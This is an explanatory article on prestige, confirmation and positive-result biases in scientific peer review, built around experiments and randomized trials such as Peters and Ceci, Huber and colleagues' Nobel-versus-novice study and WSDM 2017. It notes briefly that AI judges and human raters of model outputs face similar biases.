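# Prestige, novelty and conformity biases in peer review and in AI judges

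## How peer review works and what counts as bias

In peer review, experts in a field judge research before a journal publishes it, a conference accepts it or a funder pays for it. Careers and budgets depend on their verdicts, yet reviewers have little direct evidence of whether the work is right or will matter. They may therefore rely on who the author is and where the author works, how far the work departs from what the field is used to, or what they or other reviewers already believe. Prestige bias is better treatment of the same work because its author or institution is well regarded. Similar questions now arise about language models that score and rank text, and about the people who rate what such models write.

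Formal peer review is fairly recent. Tennant, Dugan and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-disciplinary perspective on emergent and future innovations in peer review*, trace its early forms to the learned societies of the 17th century, when the editors of journals such as the Royal Society's *Philosophical Transactions* mostly decided what to print themselves. As journals grew more specialized in the 19th century, they began to consult outside experts. The term "peer review" appeared in the scientific press only in the 1960s, and *Nature* did not make peer review a formal part of its process until 1973.

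### From submission to decision

An author who submits a paper to a journal often suggests suitable reviewers and lists people who should not see the work. An editor reads the paper first and may reject it without consulting anyone outside, which is called desk rejection. Otherwise, the editor sends it to a few experts, who work for free. According to *A Troubled Tradition*, in American Scientist, they assess its originality, importance, validity and clarity, and write comments for the author, usually anonymously. The reviewers only advise, and the editor decides whether to publish, reject or ask for revisions. Because the editor also chooses the reviewers, they hold much of the power, but they rarely put their own judgment in writing.

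In computer science, conferences publish full papers and have much of the role that journals have in other fields. Authors submit their papers by a shared deadline, and the program chairs, who run the selection, distribute them among a large pool of reviewers. Each paper typically receives three or more reviews with numerical scores. At many conferences, the authors then write a short reply, the reviewers read one another's reports and discuss the paper, and a more senior reviewer (often called an area chair) recommends a decision to the program chairs. Because all the papers compete at once for a limited number of places, the decision is closer to a ranking than a journal editor's is, and authors have less chance to get a paper accepted by revising it.

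Reviewers of grant applications judge work that nobody has done yet. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds biomedical research, describes its procedure in its *Request for Information (RFI) on Proposed Changes to Reporting Outcomes* (2026). At least three members of a panel of scientists write critiques and give the application a preliminary score from 1 (best) to 9. The panel normally discusses only the better-scoring half of applications. After the discussion, every member votes a score, including those who wrote no critique, and the average becomes the final score. NIH staff weigh that score against the agency's priorities and propose a funding plan, and the leaders of the institute concerned make the awards. Under NIH's *Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices* (2026), however, most panels discuss only 30 to 35% of applications in the round that ends in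 January 2027, though the middle third remains eligible for funding. In August 2026 the agency also proposed replacing the final scores it releases, even to its own program staff, with broad categories, partly because it regards the scores as estimates that can distinguish between applications only to a limited extent.

### Who sees whose name

In single-blind review, reviewers see the authors' names, but authors do not see the reviewers' names. In double-blind review, neither group sees the other's names. NISO's *Standard Terminology for Peer Review* (2023), an American standard for journals, replaces "blind" with "anonymized" but makes the same distinction. In both forms, the deciding editor still sees everyone's name. Only a third, rarer form, "triple anonymized", also hides the authors' names from the editor. Double-blind review therefore does not stop an editor from desk-rejecting papers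 by little-known authors more readily.

Removing authors' names from a manuscript may not stop reviewers from working out whose work it is. Samuel Goudsmit, who edited the *Physical Review*, wrote in 1967 that a competent reviewer can tell at a glance where a piece of physics was done and under whose guidance, and that removing all such clues would leave nothing worth judging. Some funders want reviewers to know who the applicants are. Boudreau (2026) notes in *Field Experiments in the Science of Science* that the MacArthur Fellowships and the Howard Hughes Medical Institute's investigator program choose people rather than projects, so the applicant's identity is part of what reviewers assess.

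### Judging what nobody can yet measure

Bias in peer review is hard to study because researchers have no independent measure of a paper's quality at the time of review to compare with the verdicts. Reviewers seldom repeat an experiment or reanalyze the data. According to Boudreau, they infer soundness from the choice of methods, the argument and the fit with existing knowledge, which a new contribution is meant to change. Importance is even harder to judge, because it depends on what other people later do with the work.

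A common substitute is to measure whether reviewers agree, and they do a little. Aczel, Barwich and colleagues (2025), in *The present and future of peer review*, cite a meta-analysis of 45 studies in which the average correlation between two reviewers' ratings of the same manuscript was 0.34, where 0 means no relation and 1 means perfect agreement. If each rating is the sum of a component common to all reviewers and independent noise, the common component accounts for about a third of the variation in scores. Averaging several reviewers' ratings gives more consistent scores. On the same assumptions, the averages from two separate sets of three reviewers would correlate at about 0.6.

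Results for grant review are similar. In 1981 Cole, Cole and Simon reported on 150 applications to the US National Science Foundation that had each been judged again by about a dozen new reviewers. According to Boudreau, the new average scores correlated with the old ones at 0.60 to 0.66, and the funding decision would have been reversed for 25 to 30% of the applications. The unfunded half of the sample had only narrowly missed funding, so the share of reversals would presumably be smaller in a pool that included clearly weak applications.

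Two specialists may disagree about a paper because they focus on different features of it, each with good reason, so low agreement is not in itself evidence of bias. High agreement is not evidence of accuracy either, since reviewers may agree because they share a bias, such as favoring a famous laboratory.

The other substitute is to wait and count citations. This takes years, citation habits differ between fields, and a rejected paper may lose readers because it was rejected. A more serious problem is that authors' names also influence readers. The sociologist Robert Merton's 1968 paper *The Matthew Effect in Science* drew on Harriet Zuckerman's interviews with Nobel laureates, who repeatedly observed that eminent scientists get too much credit for their contributions and unknown ones too little for comparable work. Merton named this the Matthew effect, after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew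 in which those who have receive more. It showed up mainly when scientists of unequal fame wrote a paper together or made the same discovery independently.

Merton also proposed that a contribution is more visible when a high-ranking scientist introduces it. Scientists have to choose what to read, and one study Merton cites found that any one chemist reads about half of one percent of the articles in chemistry journals. Citation counts may therefore reflect the same prestige effect that a researcher is using them to detect. Aczel and colleagues note that prominent journals have rejected work that later became a citation classic or led to a Nobel Prize. These cases show that reviewers make mistakes, but people collect them because they are famous, so they are weak evidence of how common the mistakes are or whom they hurt.

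### Bias and disparity

To call a reviewer biased is to assume a standard that the reviewer departs from. *Bias in peer review* (Lee, Sugimoto and colleagues, 2013) makes this point about research on the subject as a whole, and adds that the methods used in that research leave the existence and extent of many supposed biases in question. Here, bias means a departure from impartiality, which requires reviewers to apply the same criteria in the same way to every author and every kind of work. This definition adapts Lee and Schunn's (2011) description of impartiality in science as the ability of any observer to recognize evidence and see its bearing on a theory in the same way.

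Merton's closely related norm of universalism holds that scientists should evaluate claims by the same impersonal criteria, regardless of the personal or social attributes of the person who makes them. *Does single blind peer review hinder newcomers?* reports that a debate over hiding authors' names began in the 1950s and that advocates of the practice drew support from this norm. Studies of reviewer bias and pressure from women in the United States prompted journals in management, economics and psychology to adopt it from the mid-1970s.

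The psychologist Hal Arkes, quoted in *Do Author-Suggested Reviewers Rate Submissions More Favorably than Editor-Suggested Reviewers?*, instead defines bias as any systematic effect on ratings that is unrelated to the true quality of the work, so random error does not count. The two definitions can give different results when a reviewer treats a well-known university as a clue that the unseen laboratory work was careful. If the clue is a good one, the reviewer is arguably not biased under Arkes's definition. Under the impartiality definition the reviewer is biased, because two identical papers get different treatment. Economists use the term "statistical discrimination" for this kind of inference from a group's average, and whether it is reasonable is a separate question from whether it is impartial. The impartiality definition is also practical, because researchers can test whether the same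 text fares differently under another name without knowing how good the paper is.

A disparity, by contrast, is a difference in outcomes between groups, whatever its cause. Suppose a journal receives 100 papers from researchers at rich universities and 100 from researchers at poor ones. Reviewers score each paper out of ten, and the journal accepts every paper that gets an 8 or more. It accepts 12 from the rich universities and 4 from the poor ones. Perhaps those are the papers that deserve an 8 or more, because researchers at rich universities have better equipment and more colleagues to read their drafts. In that case, the reviewers have applied the same standard to everyone. The distribution of equipment may well be unjust, but the reviewers did not cause it.

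Now suppose that 12 papers from each group deserve at least an 8, but the reviewers take a point off every paper from a poor university. Only the 4 papers from there that deserve at least a 9 are accepted. The journal again accepts 12 papers from one group and 4 from the other, but this time the reviewers are biased. Equal acceptance rates would not rule out bias either. If 20 papers from the poor universities deserved at least an 8 and the reviewers' deduction left only 12 accepted, the two groups would have equal acceptance rates despite the bias.

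Aczel and colleagues observe that small biases can accumulate into large disparities. For example, if one group passes each of four successive stages at 90% of the other group's rate, its overall pass rate is about 66% of the other's, although the gap at any single stage might be too small to notice. They also observe that groups may end up with unequal outcomes even when no individual decision is biased, because people come to each decision with different experience and from different positions.

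### The first large study of referees

Empirical work on these questions more or less starts with Zuckerman and Merton's *Sociology of refereeing* (1971). Goudsmit had given them access to the archives of the *Physical Review*, which held the correspondence and decisions on all 14,512 manuscripts the journal received from 1948 to 1956. They sorted physicists into three ranks: 91 winners of a major award such as the Nobel Prize, 583 others notable enough for a historical survey of the profession, and the remaining 8,864, from whom they drew a sample. They followed single-author papers because the journal accepted about 95% of papers with several authors.

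The journal accepted 90% of the papers from top-ranked authors, 86% from the middle rank and 73% from the bottom. Authors in the 17 leading physics departments had 91% of their papers accepted, against 72% for authors elsewhere. Zuckerman and Merton recognized that referees might have treated eminent authors more leniently, that eminent authors might have written better papers, or both. To separate these explanations, they looked at the rank of the referee. A referee who outranks an author might be patronizing, an equal might feel solidarity or rivalry, and a junior might defer. Any of these would make the acceptance rate depend on the referee's rank relative to the author's, but it did not. Top-ranked referees favored acceptance in 55% of their judgments on middle-rank authors and 54% on bottom-rank ones; for middle-rank referees the figures were 62% and 61%. Younger physicists also did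 better than older ones within each rank, the opposite of what one would expect if accumulated power influenced decisions. Zuckerman and Merton concluded that referees applied the same standards to everyone.

That is a fair reading of the outside referees' judgments, though only 36 of the 1,083 concerned top-ranked authors, too few to break down, but it leaves out the editors. The journal's two editors decided on 87% of the papers from the top rank, 73% from the middle and 58% from the bottom without any outside referee. Among the papers sent to referees, judgments were equally favorable to the middle and bottom ranks (59% each), so the gap in overall acceptance seems to have come largely from the editors' decisions. They may have recognized good physics quickly, or they may have trusted well-known names, and there is no way to tell which from the archive. The argument from age has a similar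 weakness, because it assumes that older physicists' work had declined, which nobody had measured either.

Zuckerman and Merton knew they could settle whether an author's rank affects referees' judgments by having matched referees judge the same manuscripts under the names of physicists of different ranks. They thought this experiment would be both unethical and impractical.

### The evidence since then

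Other researchers went ahead with versions of that experiment, giving reviewers the same manuscript under different names or with different results to see whether that change alone affects the verdict. Boudreau stresses, however, that reviewers read an affiliation as a sign of training, resources and ability all at once, so experimenters cannot vary one of these by itself. Some journals and conferences have randomly assigned real submissions to single-blind or double-blind review to measure how hiding authors' names affects actual decisions. Where a venue changed its rule on hiding names for everybody, analysts compare the years before and after to see whether different authors got in, though something else that changed in the same period may explain the difference. Researchers can use submission and funding records, which cover far more cases than any experiment, to measure how large a disparity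 is, but seldom to learn why it exists. Experimenters also show reviewers other people's opinions to measure herding, the movement of a judgment toward views already expressed. Theorists work out when a reputation is worth relying on. Economists use outcome tests, which compare how accepted work from different groups later performs, to check whether one group had to meet a higher standard.

Much of this also applies to artificial intelligence. An AI judge is a language model (the kind of system behind a chatbot) used to score, rank or review a piece of work. A human rater is a person whom a developer pays or asks to score or compare an AI system's outputs. When a rater picks the better of two outputs, the choice is recorded as preference data, which developers use to train and evaluate models. Like peer reviewers, AI judges and human raters must give a verdict on a text, often with no correct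 answer to check it against, and they may see a famous name, a confident tone or a majority opinion as they do so. Experiments on AI judges are cheaper, though. In a name-swap experiment, identical text is judged under different authors' names or affiliations. A researcher can repeat this thousands of times on one model, which need not retain any memory of earlier trials.

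## Experiments that give reviewers the same paper with different names or results

Zuckerman and Merton ruled out experiments with altered manuscripts in 1971, but psychologists were running them within a few years. An experimenter prepares versions of a paper that differ in one feature, such as the author's name or the direction of the result, and randomly assigns reviewers to the versions. Because every version is equally good, a systematic difference between the verdicts must come from the altered feature.

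### Published articles under invented names

The most famous of these experiments lacked random assignment. Peters and Ceci (1982), in *Peer-review practices of psychological journals*, took one article from each of 12 respected journals, all by researchers at prestigious American psychology departments. They replaced the authors' names and institutions with invented ones, such as the Tri-Valley Center for Human Potential, and sent each article back to the journal that had published it 18 to 32 months earlier. All the journals showed reviewers the authors' names and typically rejected about 80% of submissions. Only three of the 38 editors and reviewers recognized a resubmission. The journals rejected eight of the nine articles that went on to full review. Sixteen of the 18 referees advised against publication, often citing "serious methodological flaws".

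Peters and Ceci did not resubmit a control group of published articles under names as prestigious as the originals, so nobody knows how many of those the journals would have rejected. If each journal had rejected 80% of submissions at random, there would have been about a 44% chance of at least eight of the nine articles being rejected. Journals presumably select better than chance, and articles that had already been accepted once should have had an advantage, but reviewers agree so little with one another that it may have been modest.

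Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022), in *Nobel and novice*, raise this objection and several others. Peters and Ceci changed the authors' names and institutions together, and they replaced real universities with fictitious non-academic organizations. Some of the articles may also no longer have been new to the field. The data cannot show whether the rejections came from inconsistency, prestige bias or both.

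### A famous name against no name

Kanu Okike, a physician in Honolulu, and colleagues compared reviews of the same manuscript with and without authors' names in an experiment published in *JAMA* in 2016. They wrote a fake manuscript about communication and safety in surgery and planted five subtle errors in it. The journal *Clinical Orthopaedics and Related Research* sent it to reviewers. According to Retraction Watch's *Reviewers may rate papers differently when blinded to authors’ identities* (2016), 62 reviewers assessed the version with names and 57 assessed the one without. *Single-blind vs double-blind peer review and effect of author prestige* (Medical Xpress, 2016) reports that the supposed authors were two past presidents of the American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons from prominent institutions. Reviewers knew that a study would take place at some point and could opt out, but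 *Does author prestige influence peer review?* (Flemming, 2016) notes that they did not know this manuscript was part of it.

Among reviewers who saw the famous names, 87% recommended acceptance, compared with 68% of those who saw no names. Given the sample sizes, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 4 to 34 percentage points. Reviewers who saw the names also gave scores about one point out of ten higher in all eight rating categories, and the difference was statistically significant in seven. One category was the methods section, which was identical in both versions.

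The two groups, however, caught about the same number of planted errors. The study's entry in a trial registry, *NCT02739737*, lists a prediction that reviewers would catch fewer under famous names. The researchers submitted that entry in April 2016, eight months after they had finished collecting data, so it is not evidence that they had settled on their predictions in advance. Perhaps the names made reviewers more generous without making them less careful. It is also possible that reviewers caught too few errors for a difference to show, since both groups found fewer than one of the five on average.

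A reader commenting on the Retraction Watch interview pointed out that Okike and colleagues never varied prestige. They compared a paper showing famous authors' names with the same paper showing no names, and reviewers may be harsher on anonymous papers in general. Unfamiliarity with anonymous papers is an unlikely reason, because this journal lets authors choose whether reviewers see their names, so its reviewers see both kinds. But to rule out a general effect of anonymity, an experiment also needs a version with an unknown author's name.

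### A Nobel laureate, a novice and no name

Huber and colleagues used a real paper on speculation in asset markets that two members of their team had written together. Vernon Smith had won the Nobel prize in economics in 2002 and had about 54,000 citations, while Sabiou Inoua was an early-career research associate with 42. Both worked at Chapman University in California, so the affiliation stayed the same. Neither had posted or presented the paper anywhere, so reviewers could not find out who wrote it by searching for the title. The team submitted the paper to the *Journal of Behavioral and Experimental Finance*, and one of the journal's two chief editors, who was also on the team, invited the reviewers.

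An author's name in the invitation may influence who agrees to review a paper, and the name on the manuscript may influence what reviewers think of it. To measure these effects separately, the researchers divided 3,299 potential reviewers among five conditions. In two conditions, the same name, either Smith's or Inoua's, appeared in both the invitation and the manuscript. In the other three, the invitation gave no name, and those who accepted received a manuscript with Smith's name, Inoua's name or neither. The researchers assigned everyone at an institution to the same condition so that colleagues who discussed the paper would not discover that they had different versions.

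Naming Smith in the invitation made people more likely to agree to review. Among those who answered, 38.5% agreed when the invitation named Smith, 30.7% when it named nobody and 28.5% when it named Inoua. The difference between the last two figures could easily be due to chance.

The verdicts differed much more:

| Name in invitation | Name on manuscript | Reports | Recommended rejection | Recommended acceptance or minor revision |
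|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Smith | 102 | 23% | 59% |
| None | None | 110 | 48% | 24% |
| None | Inoua | 101 | 65% | 10% |
| Smith | Smith | 107 | 19% | 51% |
| Inoua | Inoua | 114 | 52% | 18% |

The top three rows give the best comparison, because those reviewers had all accepted an invitation that didn't name an author. Compared with showing no name, showing Smith's name lowered the share who recommended rejection by 26 percentage points, and showing Inoua's raised it by 17. Since the paper did worse with an unknown name than with no name, general harshness toward anonymous papers cannot explain the laureate's advantage. Such harshness is also a less likely explanation of Okike and colleagues' result.

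The laureate's gain looks 9 points larger than the novice's loss, but by a rough calculation, the margin of error on that difference is more than 20 points. The difference is clearer in the share of reviewers who recommended acceptance or minor revision, which rose by 35 points with Smith's name and fell by 14 with Inoua's. But only 24% of reviewers recommended either for the anonymous version, so the share could not have fallen by more than 24 points.

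The bottom two rows are closer to what happens at a journal whose invitations name the author. Of the reviewers who agreed to review the paper knowing it was Inoua's, 52% recommended rejection, compared with 65% of those who discovered the name later. The 52% is less than 4 points above the rejection rate for the anonymous version, and the difference is not statistically significant. Smith's version kept an advantage of 29 points over the anonymous one. In ordinary single-blind review, hiding the name may therefore have helped this unknown author little, because the reviewers most put off by it would have tended to decline. Hiding the famous author's name would still have greatly reduced the paper's chances.

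Reviewers also answered six standard questions about the paper. Those who saw Smith's name answered all six more favorably than those who saw Inoua's name or no name. Those who saw Inoua's name answered three less favorably than those who saw no name: whether the information was new, whether the data supported the conclusions, and whether the figures, which were the same in every version, were appropriate. Huber and colleagues suspect a halo effect, in which a good impression of the author spreads to everything else. Reviewers with more citations of their own were no less influenced by the name. Reviewers were probably not trying to win favor, since the authors would not learn who had reviewed the paper. Some may also have treated Smith's record as a reasonable clue to the paper's quality.

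All of this comes from a single finance paper. The reviewers knew that their reports would be part of a study, but not what it was about, and about a fifth of those who accepted the invitation then withheld their consent. Huber and colleagues add that Inoua is dark-skinned and Smith is light-skinned, so racial bias may have contributed to the gap. Other researchers have tested for racial bias more directly with altered grant applications.

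### Results that reviewers do not want to hear

Experimenters can also omit authors' names and vary the reported results. *Publication Prejudices* (Mahoney, 1977), apparently the first controlled experiment on journal reviewing, tested for confirmation bias, or judging work more favorably because its conclusions match one's own beliefs. Psychologists were then debating whether rewarding children for an activity makes them less interested in it once the rewards stop. Behaviorists, who used rewards to change behavior, mostly denied that it does. Mahoney recruited 75 reviewers from a leading behaviorist journal's list of guest reviewers and assumed that they shared the journal's outlook.

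All the reviewers received the same introduction and methods section, which described a fictitious experiment on preschool children. In one version of the results, the rewarded children stayed interested. In another, Mahoney swapped the labels and data of two curves, so that the rewarded children lost interest. The effect was equally clear in both versions, so a general preference for clear findings cannot explain a difference in how reviewers judged them. Other reviewers received ambiguous results or none at all.

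Reviewers rated the identical methods an average of 4.2 on a scale from 0 to 6 when the results suited behaviorists, and 2.4 when they did not. The average recommendation fell from 3.2 to 1.8, roughly from acceptance after revision to between major revision and rejection. One reviewer of the unwelcome version complained that the paper had so many problems that it was hard to know which to raise first. Reviewers who saw no results gave an average recommendation of 3.4, which suggests that unwelcome results hurt the paper more than welcome ones helped it. This comparison is weaker because those reviewers knew the paper was unfinished.

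A typing error in the methods section divided eight children into groups of three, which is impossible. Only 3 of the 12 reviewers who received welcome results pointed this out, compared with 10 of the 14 who received unwelcome ones. The groups were small, and the difference in methods ratings only just reached statistical significance, but the ratings and the missed error both suggest that reviewers were less critical of the methods when they welcomed the results. Reviewers who had read the same version also agreed very little. Their ratings of the methods section had a correlation of 0.03, although the reviewers had predicted 0.69.

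Mahoney's reviewers were presumably all on the same side, but Jonathan Koehler's 1993 experiment on extrasensory perception included both sides of a dispute. *Koehler's influence on my prior beliefs* (Ersby, 2013) reports that Koehler asked 195 parapsychologists and 131 members of skeptics' organizations to evaluate a hypothetical telepathy study. Some versions described careful methods and others poor ones, and in either case the result could be positive or negative. About a third of those contacted replied.

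Each side gave better ratings to studies that agreed with it. Koehler had found the same pattern among 297 advanced graduate students in the sciences. Their judgments of the methods also varied with the conclusion, but broad judgments, such as overall quality, varied more than answers to narrower questions, such as whether the randomization was adequate.

Koehler's design can also distinguish confirmation bias from a general preference for positive results. The skeptics appeared more biased than the parapsychologists, though the difference was only marginally significant. A general preference for positive results would have had the opposite effect, because it would add to the parapsychologists' preference for positive telepathy studies and reduce the skeptics' preference for negative ones. This reasoning assumes that the two groups were equally attached to their own views, which may not be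 true.

In a 1994 study, Edzard Ernst and Karl Resch sent the same paper on electrical nerve stimulation, a disputed treatment for pain, to experts who had taken a position for or against the treatment. Supporters judged the paper more favorably than opponents did. Opinions cannot be assigned at random, so other differences between the two groups, such as their training, may explain some of the gap. Every reviewer read the same conclusion, so the study also cannot show whether changing the conclusion would change how reviewers rate identical methods.

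### A preference for positive findings

A reviewer with no stake in a question may still prefer a study that found a difference. Emerson and colleagues tested this in 2010 with a made-up trial of antibiotics in orthopedic surgery. All the patients received a dose before the operation, and half received antibiotics for another 24 hours afterward. In one version of the paper, one regimen was better at preventing infection, and in the other version there was no difference. Science News' *Journal bias* explains that the team chose this topic because surgeons were debating it and either answer, including no difference, would have mattered to patients.

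Reviewers for two orthopedic journals returned 210 reports. Of those who read the version with a positive result, 97% recommended publication, compared with 80% of those who read the version with a null result. The gap was much wider at *The Journal of Bone and Joint Surgery* (98% vs. 71%) than at *Clinical Orthopaedics and Related Research* (97% vs. 90%), where it was not statistically significant.

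The European Association of Science Editors' summary *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010) lists two further effects. Reviewers gave the identical methods section a higher average score in the positive version (8.2 against 7.5). They also found about half as many of the five planted errors in that version (0.41 on average against 0.85). Famous names had no such effect on error detection in the experiment by Okike and colleagues. Seth Leopold supervised that experiment and was a member of both teams. Perhaps reviewers who dislike a result look for what went wrong with the study, whereas those who admire an author have no particular reason to check less. This is only a guess, because reviewers found so few errors in both experiments.

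Leopold argued that even reviewers who found the null result uninteresting had no reason to mark down the methods. Confirmation bias may also have affected the ratings, because the team did not measure what the reviewers already believed about antibiotics. If most of them favored the regimen that did better, the positive version also confirmed their belief.

### When doubting a result is reasonable

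It can be reasonable for reviewers to trust a study less because of what it found. A methods section never describes everything about how a study was done, so an implausible result is a sign that something may have gone wrong. Suppose a reviewer believes that 80% of studies with a given methods section are sound. A sound study gets the right answer 95% of the time, and a flawed one is equally likely to report an effect or no effect. If the reviewer thinks there is a 1% chance that telepathy exists, a sound study should report it only about 6% of the time, and a flawed one 50% of the time. By Bayes' rule, a positive result should then reduce the reviewer's confidence that the study is sound from 80% to about 32%, and a negative result should raise it to about 88%. For a parapsychologist who is 99% sure that telepathy exists, the two figures are reversed.

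Two reviewers who reason correctly can therefore rate identical methods differently. Koehler concluded that the pattern in the data might be defensible on these grounds, but also gave reasons against judging research this way. Slate Star Codex's *The Control Group Is Out Of Control* (2014) also supports the defense, arguing that parapsychologists produce experimental evidence that meets the usual standards about as easily as other scientists do. If psychic powers do not exist, then meeting those standards is not enough to make a result credible.

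A later experiment by Ernst and Resch drew a similar objection. According to Geoff Watts in *Times Higher Education*, they and a colleague covertly tested reviewers' prejudices about unconventional medicine. Reviewers read about either hydroxycitrate, a conventional treatment for obesity, or a homeopathic preparation of sulphur, and favored the conventional one. The Scientist's *Biased Reviewers?* criticizes Ernst for never considering whether there was any scientific reason to expect the homeopathic treatment to work. If there was none, reviewers had grounds to be more suspicious of it.

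The defense covers only some of the findings. Either result of the antibiotics trial was plausible, so neither should have made reviewers doubt the methods. The defense also doesn't excuse reviewers for missing errors. An impossible number of children is an error whatever the study found, and reviewers who check only the papers they disagree with will let through mistakes that favor their own side. If reviewers mark down contrary results because the literature points the other way, fewer of those results will be published, the literature will look more unanimous than the research behind it, and later reviewers will be more confident than the evidence warrants.

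### From altered papers to real decisions

Where experimenters assigned the versions at random, the altered name or result caused the difference in the verdicts. It is much harder to estimate how often such effects change what journals publish, partly because their size depends on the paper. Reviewers who saw Huber and colleagues' test paper without an author's name were almost evenly divided, so adding a name could change many recommendations. A name would matter less for a paper that nearly everyone wants to reject. Few submissions come from Nobel laureates, and many reviewers will not recognize the name on a typical one.

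An editor may notice that a report is unfair and discount it, but an editor who only counts votes will increase the bias. If three reviewers judge independently at the rates in that experiment and the editor follows the majority, the chance of rejection is about 13% for the laureate, 47% for the anonymous paper and 72% for the novice. The gap between laureate and novice grows from 43 percentage points to 59, because adding reviewers averages out their individual quirks but not a bias they share.

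Evidence of a bias toward positive results is weaker in real submissions. *Publication bias in editorial decision making* followed reports of controlled trials submitted for publication. Those with positive results were 1.36 times as likely to be published as those with negative ones (95% confidence interval 0.99 to 1.88). After adjustment for study quality and other characteristics, the odds ratio was 1.30 (0.87 to 1.96). These figures are compatible with no bias and also with a substantial one. Authors may also have submitted only their stronger negative trials, which would hide some of the bias. Discover describes a later, preregistered experiment with dummy submissions and notes that the few earlier experiments of this kind had generally found larger effects.

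## Randomized trials that hide authors' names on real submissions

A journal or conference can also hide authors' names from a random share of reviewers during its normal review process. The results then cover all its submissions rather than a single test paper.

Organizers can randomize either the papers or the reviewers. If they randomize papers, either all the reviewers of a given paper see the names or none do, and the editor decides as usual, so the trial can measure the effect on decisions. But the two groups contain different papers, so the trial needs many papers for differences in quality to average out. If organizers randomize reviewers, each paper goes to some people who see the names and some who don't. This compares verdicts on identical work, so it needs fewer papers. However, each paper gets one decision based on both kinds of review, so researchers can measure the effect on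 scores but not on acceptances.

In both designs, the average effect of hiding names is a poor measure of prestige bias. Suppose that half the authors are well known and half are unknown, and that visible names raise the acceptance rate of the first group from 20% to 30% and lower that of the second from 20% to 10%. The overall rate is 20% either way, despite the heavy bias. Researchers therefore need to test whether the gap between the groups changes when names are hidden. When papers are randomized, measuring that change takes about four times as many papers as measuring a change in the average with the same precision, even if the groups are equally large.

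### The American Economic Review

In the 1980s, a committee on the status of women in economics worried that referees who saw authors' names might be harder on women. The editors of the *American Economic Review* asked Rebecca Blank to test this. Snodgrass's *Single- Versus Double-Blind Reviewing* reports that the journal put every other paper through double-blind review for two years. An editorial assistant removed the author's name and affiliation from these papers and usually checked the first page for other clues.

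Blank (1991), in *The Effects of Double-Blind versus Single-Blind Reviewing*, reported that referees were more critical when they could not see authors' names, and that the journal accepted fewer of those papers. Acceptance rates fell for authors at near-top universities and outside academia, but were about the same for authors at top-ranked universities, low-ranked universities and colleges. Medoff, in *Editorial favoritism in economics?*, gives the ranks: the top five universities were unaffected, while those ranked 6 to 50 had lower acceptance rates under double-blind review. For some groups, the fall was more than seven percentage points.

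Largent and Snodgrass (2016), in *Blind Peer Review by Academic Journals*, report these results correctly, but then suggest that double-blind review may be especially important for reducing bias against authors in the middle ranks. This can give the opposite impression of Blank's trial, where visible names helped the upper part of that middle group.

Showing names seems to have helped authors at near-top universities more than it hurt those at obscure ones. Still, authors at low-ranked universities might have gained if the journal had hidden every author's name. With the same number of pages to fill and fewer favorable reports, the editors would presumably have lowered their standards for everyone. The results for the top five universities are harder to interpret. Their papers may have been good enough not to need help from the names, or referees may have recognized the authors anyway.

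The results were inconclusive on the question that prompted the trial. According to Largent and Snodgrass, women's acceptance rate was 3.8 points below men's when referees saw the names and 1 point below when they did not, but the change in the gap was not statistically significant. The journal still adopted double-blind review. Orley Ashenfelter, quoted by Laband in *Does the 'blindness' of peer review influence manuscript selection efficiency?*, believed the board was persuaded by the finding that names affected which papers got in, even though the nature of any bias remained unclear. In 2011 the American Economic Association went back to single-blind review at its journals, partly because search engines had made authors easy to find, according to Inside Higher Ed.

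### Medical journals in the 1990s

Medical editors ran several trials in the 1990s, mostly to test whether hiding authors' names improved reviews. McNutt and colleagues (1990) sent each of 127 manuscripts to two reviewers for the *Journal of General Internal Medicine* and removed the names from one copy. The editors rated the reviews of the anonymous copies more highly. But the reviewers who received those copies could tell they were in an experiment and may have taken more care.

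Later trials did not confirm this result. Justice and colleagues (1998) used the same design at five journals and found no significant difference in review quality, as judged by either editors or authors. Van Rooyen and colleagues (1998) found almost no difference in quality at the *BMJ*, and no significant difference in reviewers' recommendations. Godlee and colleagues (1998) planted eight weaknesses in a paper that the *BMJ* had already accepted. Reviewers who saw the authors' names found about as many of them as reviewers who did not.

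*Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* (Bruce, Chauvin and colleagues, 2016) pooled the medical trials. Hiding names improved the quality of reviews by an estimated 0.12 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.12 to 0.36). The estimate for rejection was even less precise, as anonymity might have cut the odds that a reviewer recommended rejection by more than half or raised them by 50%. Both estimates are averages over all authors. As Bruce and colleagues point out, the aim of hiding names is fairness rather than better reports, so finding no difference in quality does not mean that anonymity is useless.

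One of the medical trials considered authors' publication records. Fisher and colleagues (1994) had four people review each of 57 manuscripts for a pediatrics journal, two with authors' names and two without. Contrary to the usual expectation, senior authors with more publications got better scores from reviewers who could not see their names (a correlation of 0.45 between publications and better scores), but not significantly better scores from those who could (0.14). Fisher and colleagues suggested that the blinded reviewers had recognized better work. By a rough calculation, though, the difference between the two correlations could be due to chance with so few papers.

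### WSDM 2017

Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017), in *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017*, ran a larger test at a computer science conference on web search and data mining. Two of them chaired the program. They randomized the reviewers so that no paper's chances would depend on the experiment. Half of the 242 reviewers saw authors' names and affiliations in the reviewing system, and half did not. Each of the 500 papers went to two reviewers from each half, though some received only three reviews. The experiment ended before the reviewers discussed the papers, because everyone could see the names during the discussion.

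Reviewers first bid for papers, marking the ones they would like to review. Those who saw authors' names bid for 19.9 papers on average, compared with 24.9 for those who didn't. They also slightly favored papers from well-known institutions. The odds of a bid were 13% higher if the paper had an author at one of the top 50 computer science universities, and 17% higher if it had one at Google, Microsoft, Yahoo or Facebook.

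Tomkins and colleagues used the average judgment of the two blinded reviewers as a measure of a paper's quality. They then tested whether, after controlling for this measure, facts about the authors helped predict whether a reviewer who saw their names would recommend acceptance. Three of these facts did, with odds ratios of 1.63 for a famous author (someone with at least three earlier papers at the conference and 100 publications overall), 1.58 for a top university and 2.10 for a top company.

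Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and an odds ratio multiplies them. A borderline paper with a 50% chance of a favorable review has odds of 1. Multiplying by 2.10 gives odds of 2.10, which is a chance of 2.10/3.10, or about 68%. The same odds ratio makes much less difference to a very weak or very strong paper:

| Chance of a favorable review without the feature | With a famous author | With a top university | With a top company |
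|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15% | 15% | 19% |
| 50% | 62% | 61% | 68% |
| 90% | 94% | 93% | 95% |

The estimates are imprecise. For a famous author, the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.05 to 2.53, so a borderline paper's chance could be anywhere from 51% to 72%. Unlike in Blank's trial, reviewers who saw names were no more generous on average than those who did not. If the estimates are right, the names mainly changed which papers reviewers favored.

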